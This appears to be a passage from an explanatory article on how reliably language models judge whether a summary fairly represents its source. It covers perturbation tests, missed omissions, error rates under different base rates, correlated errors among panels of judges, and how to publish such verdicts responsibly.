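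Testers can also alter the source instead of the summary. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) changes a detail everywhere it appears in the source, so that a correct answer becomes wrong even though its wording stays the same. If the columnist had written "some studies", the fair summary in the table would exaggerate. If the tester deleted her second sentence, the summary that drops her exception would become fair. A judge that reacts only to suspicious phrasing will give the same verdict before and after the change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) adds paraphrases and layout changes, which should not affect the verdict.

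Testers also have to check that the summaries they label "fair" really are fair. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, examined 98 medical notes that clinicians had written as examples of good practice for two public collections. Every note differed from the transcript of its consultation in at least one important way. Deleting a fact completely was also difficult, and the edited note failed the checks in 44% of attempts, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A tester who deletes "short" from a summary should therefore check that a word with a similar meaning, such as "temporary", doesn't remain in the next line.

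Fox and colleagues then tested eight ways of asking a GPT model to judge repaired notes and flawed copies. When the copy contained added or altered information, the judges ranked it below the repaired note 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When the copy was missing information, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance.

Two of the eight designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but that figure would be misleading on its own because they also flagged 32% of the clean notes. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one worked better. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of clean notes. Another, which used a single prompt and let the model reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions. A two-sentence column is much easier to check than a medical consultation,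 but these results are a good reason to ask for a list of the column's qualifications, as the critic's prompt does.

Comparing the judge's scores with people's ratings is a useful additional test, but correlation alone can mislead. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judge's Verdict* that a judge's scores can correlate perfectly with people's even if the judge is always too harsh. Of the 54 models they tested as judges of answer accuracy, 36 correlated strongly with human ratings, but only 27 of those also passed a test of agreement.

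Good results on one subject may not carry over to another, as DeliberationJudge's failure on new questions showed. In *LLJ Cards*, a guide to using model judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend validating a judge for each new use, on a mixture of random and difficult cases. Testing more cases also gives a more precise estimate. If a judge catches 16 of 20 planted distortions, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

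### What the error rates mean for a verdict

Suppose that a test shows that a judge flags 80% of unfair summaries and 15% of fair ones, and that 30% of the summaries people submit are unfair. These rates are invented. For 1,000 summaries, the results would be:

| | Unfair | Fair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 105 | 345 |
| Passed | 60 | 595 | 655 |

About 70% of the flagged summaries are unfair (240 of 345), as are about 9% of those that passed (60 of 655). So although the judge catches most distortions and clears most fair summaries, about 30% of its flags would be wrong.

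These shares depend heavily on how common unfair summaries are. If only 5% were unfair, the same judge would flag 40 unfair summaries and about 143 fair ones, so 22% of its flags would be right. A moderator who runs every post through a chatbot should therefore expect a larger share of false alarms than one who checks only posts that people have complained about.

The flag rate is also a poor estimate of how many summaries are unfair. The judge flagged 34.5% of them, but only 30% were unfair. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction:

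true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here this is (0.345 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.30. The correction fails when the judge is very weak. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that caught only about a fifth of known types of fault flagged nothing in one set of conversations, which was almost no evidence of how many faults there were. Planted distortions may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones, so rates measured with them are only a guide.

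### Do several models do better than one?

Taking a majority vote among three judges would help a great deal if their errors were independent. If each judge flags an unfair summary with probability *p*, at least two of the three do so with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.80, this is about 90%. By the same formula, the false-alarm rate falls from 15% to about 6%. About 86% of the flagged summaries would then be unfair, up from 70%. If the three judges always made the same errors, however, the rates would stay at 80% and 15%.

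Different models' errors partly overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

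Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same in recent models that had to choose the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56. A common formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

For three judges, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. On one collection of answers, the three averaged 92% accuracy and their majority vote reached 93.3%. On a collection about safety, they averaged 71% and the vote reached only 68%.

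Such a correlation could mean, for example, that the invented judges share a single verdict on 56% of summaries and judge the rest independently. Their majority would then flag about 84% of unfair summaries and 11% of fair ones, compared with 90% and 6% if they judged every summary independently.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on a task closer to checking a summary's claims, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. Their majority vote matched the label most human annotators chose on 72.0% of items, while the best single model matched it on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they matched that label only 90.9%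 of the time. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been reasonable minority readings.

Adding more models barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found only about two effective votes in a panel of 32 (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*). Using copies of the same model helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 judges on one benchmark.

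Choosing less similar judges helps a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with weaker but less similar ones, which raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones. This roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5% on the first collection.

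A panel of models protects a user who doesn't know which judge is best, since it usually beats a badly chosen one. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries of models did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven collections. For most users, a second model from another company is worth trying, mainly because it may raise an objection that the first one missed. If it agrees with the first, that adds only weak evidence. Zhou and Lin's experiment suggests that adding the source text helps far more than adding another judge.

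### Private and public use

Chehbouni and colleagues advise users to consider what harm a wrong verdict could do. They note that the stakes of automatic summaries are far higher in healthcare than in book reviews on a forum. The same advice applies to judging summaries. A critic who consults a chatbot before publishing loses little if it raises a false alarm, because the critic can check the objection in a minute by rereading the column. If the chatbot misses a fault, the critic is no worse off than before, unless the verdict replaces a check the critic would otherwise have made. A model that objects too often can therefore still be quite useful for private checks.

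A false alarm does much more harm when somebody cites the verdict in public to accuse an opponent of misrepresentation. The accuser can also choose which verdict to cite. If five models each have a 15% false-alarm rate and err independently, there is a 56% chance that at least one will object to a fair summary. Shared errors make that chance smaller, but readers who see one screenshot can't tell how many other models the accuser tried.

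Anyone who publishes a verdict should include the full prompt, the complete answer, the exact model version and the date. Chehbouni and colleagues note that companies may update or withdraw models without notice, so others can't repeat the test if they know only that it used "ChatGPT". A newspaper or forum that acts on such verdicts needs to know the model's measured error rates on the kind of material it handles, and needs to have a person read both texts before it penalizes anyone. Zhou and Lin warn against replacing expert review with automated judges in high-stakes settings unless those judges have been tested on the subject in question.

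Often the columnist doesn't need to cite the model. If a chatbot flags that a critic has left "after a sudden shock" out of her sentence, she can publish the original next to the critic's version, and readers can compare the two without trusting the chatbot.
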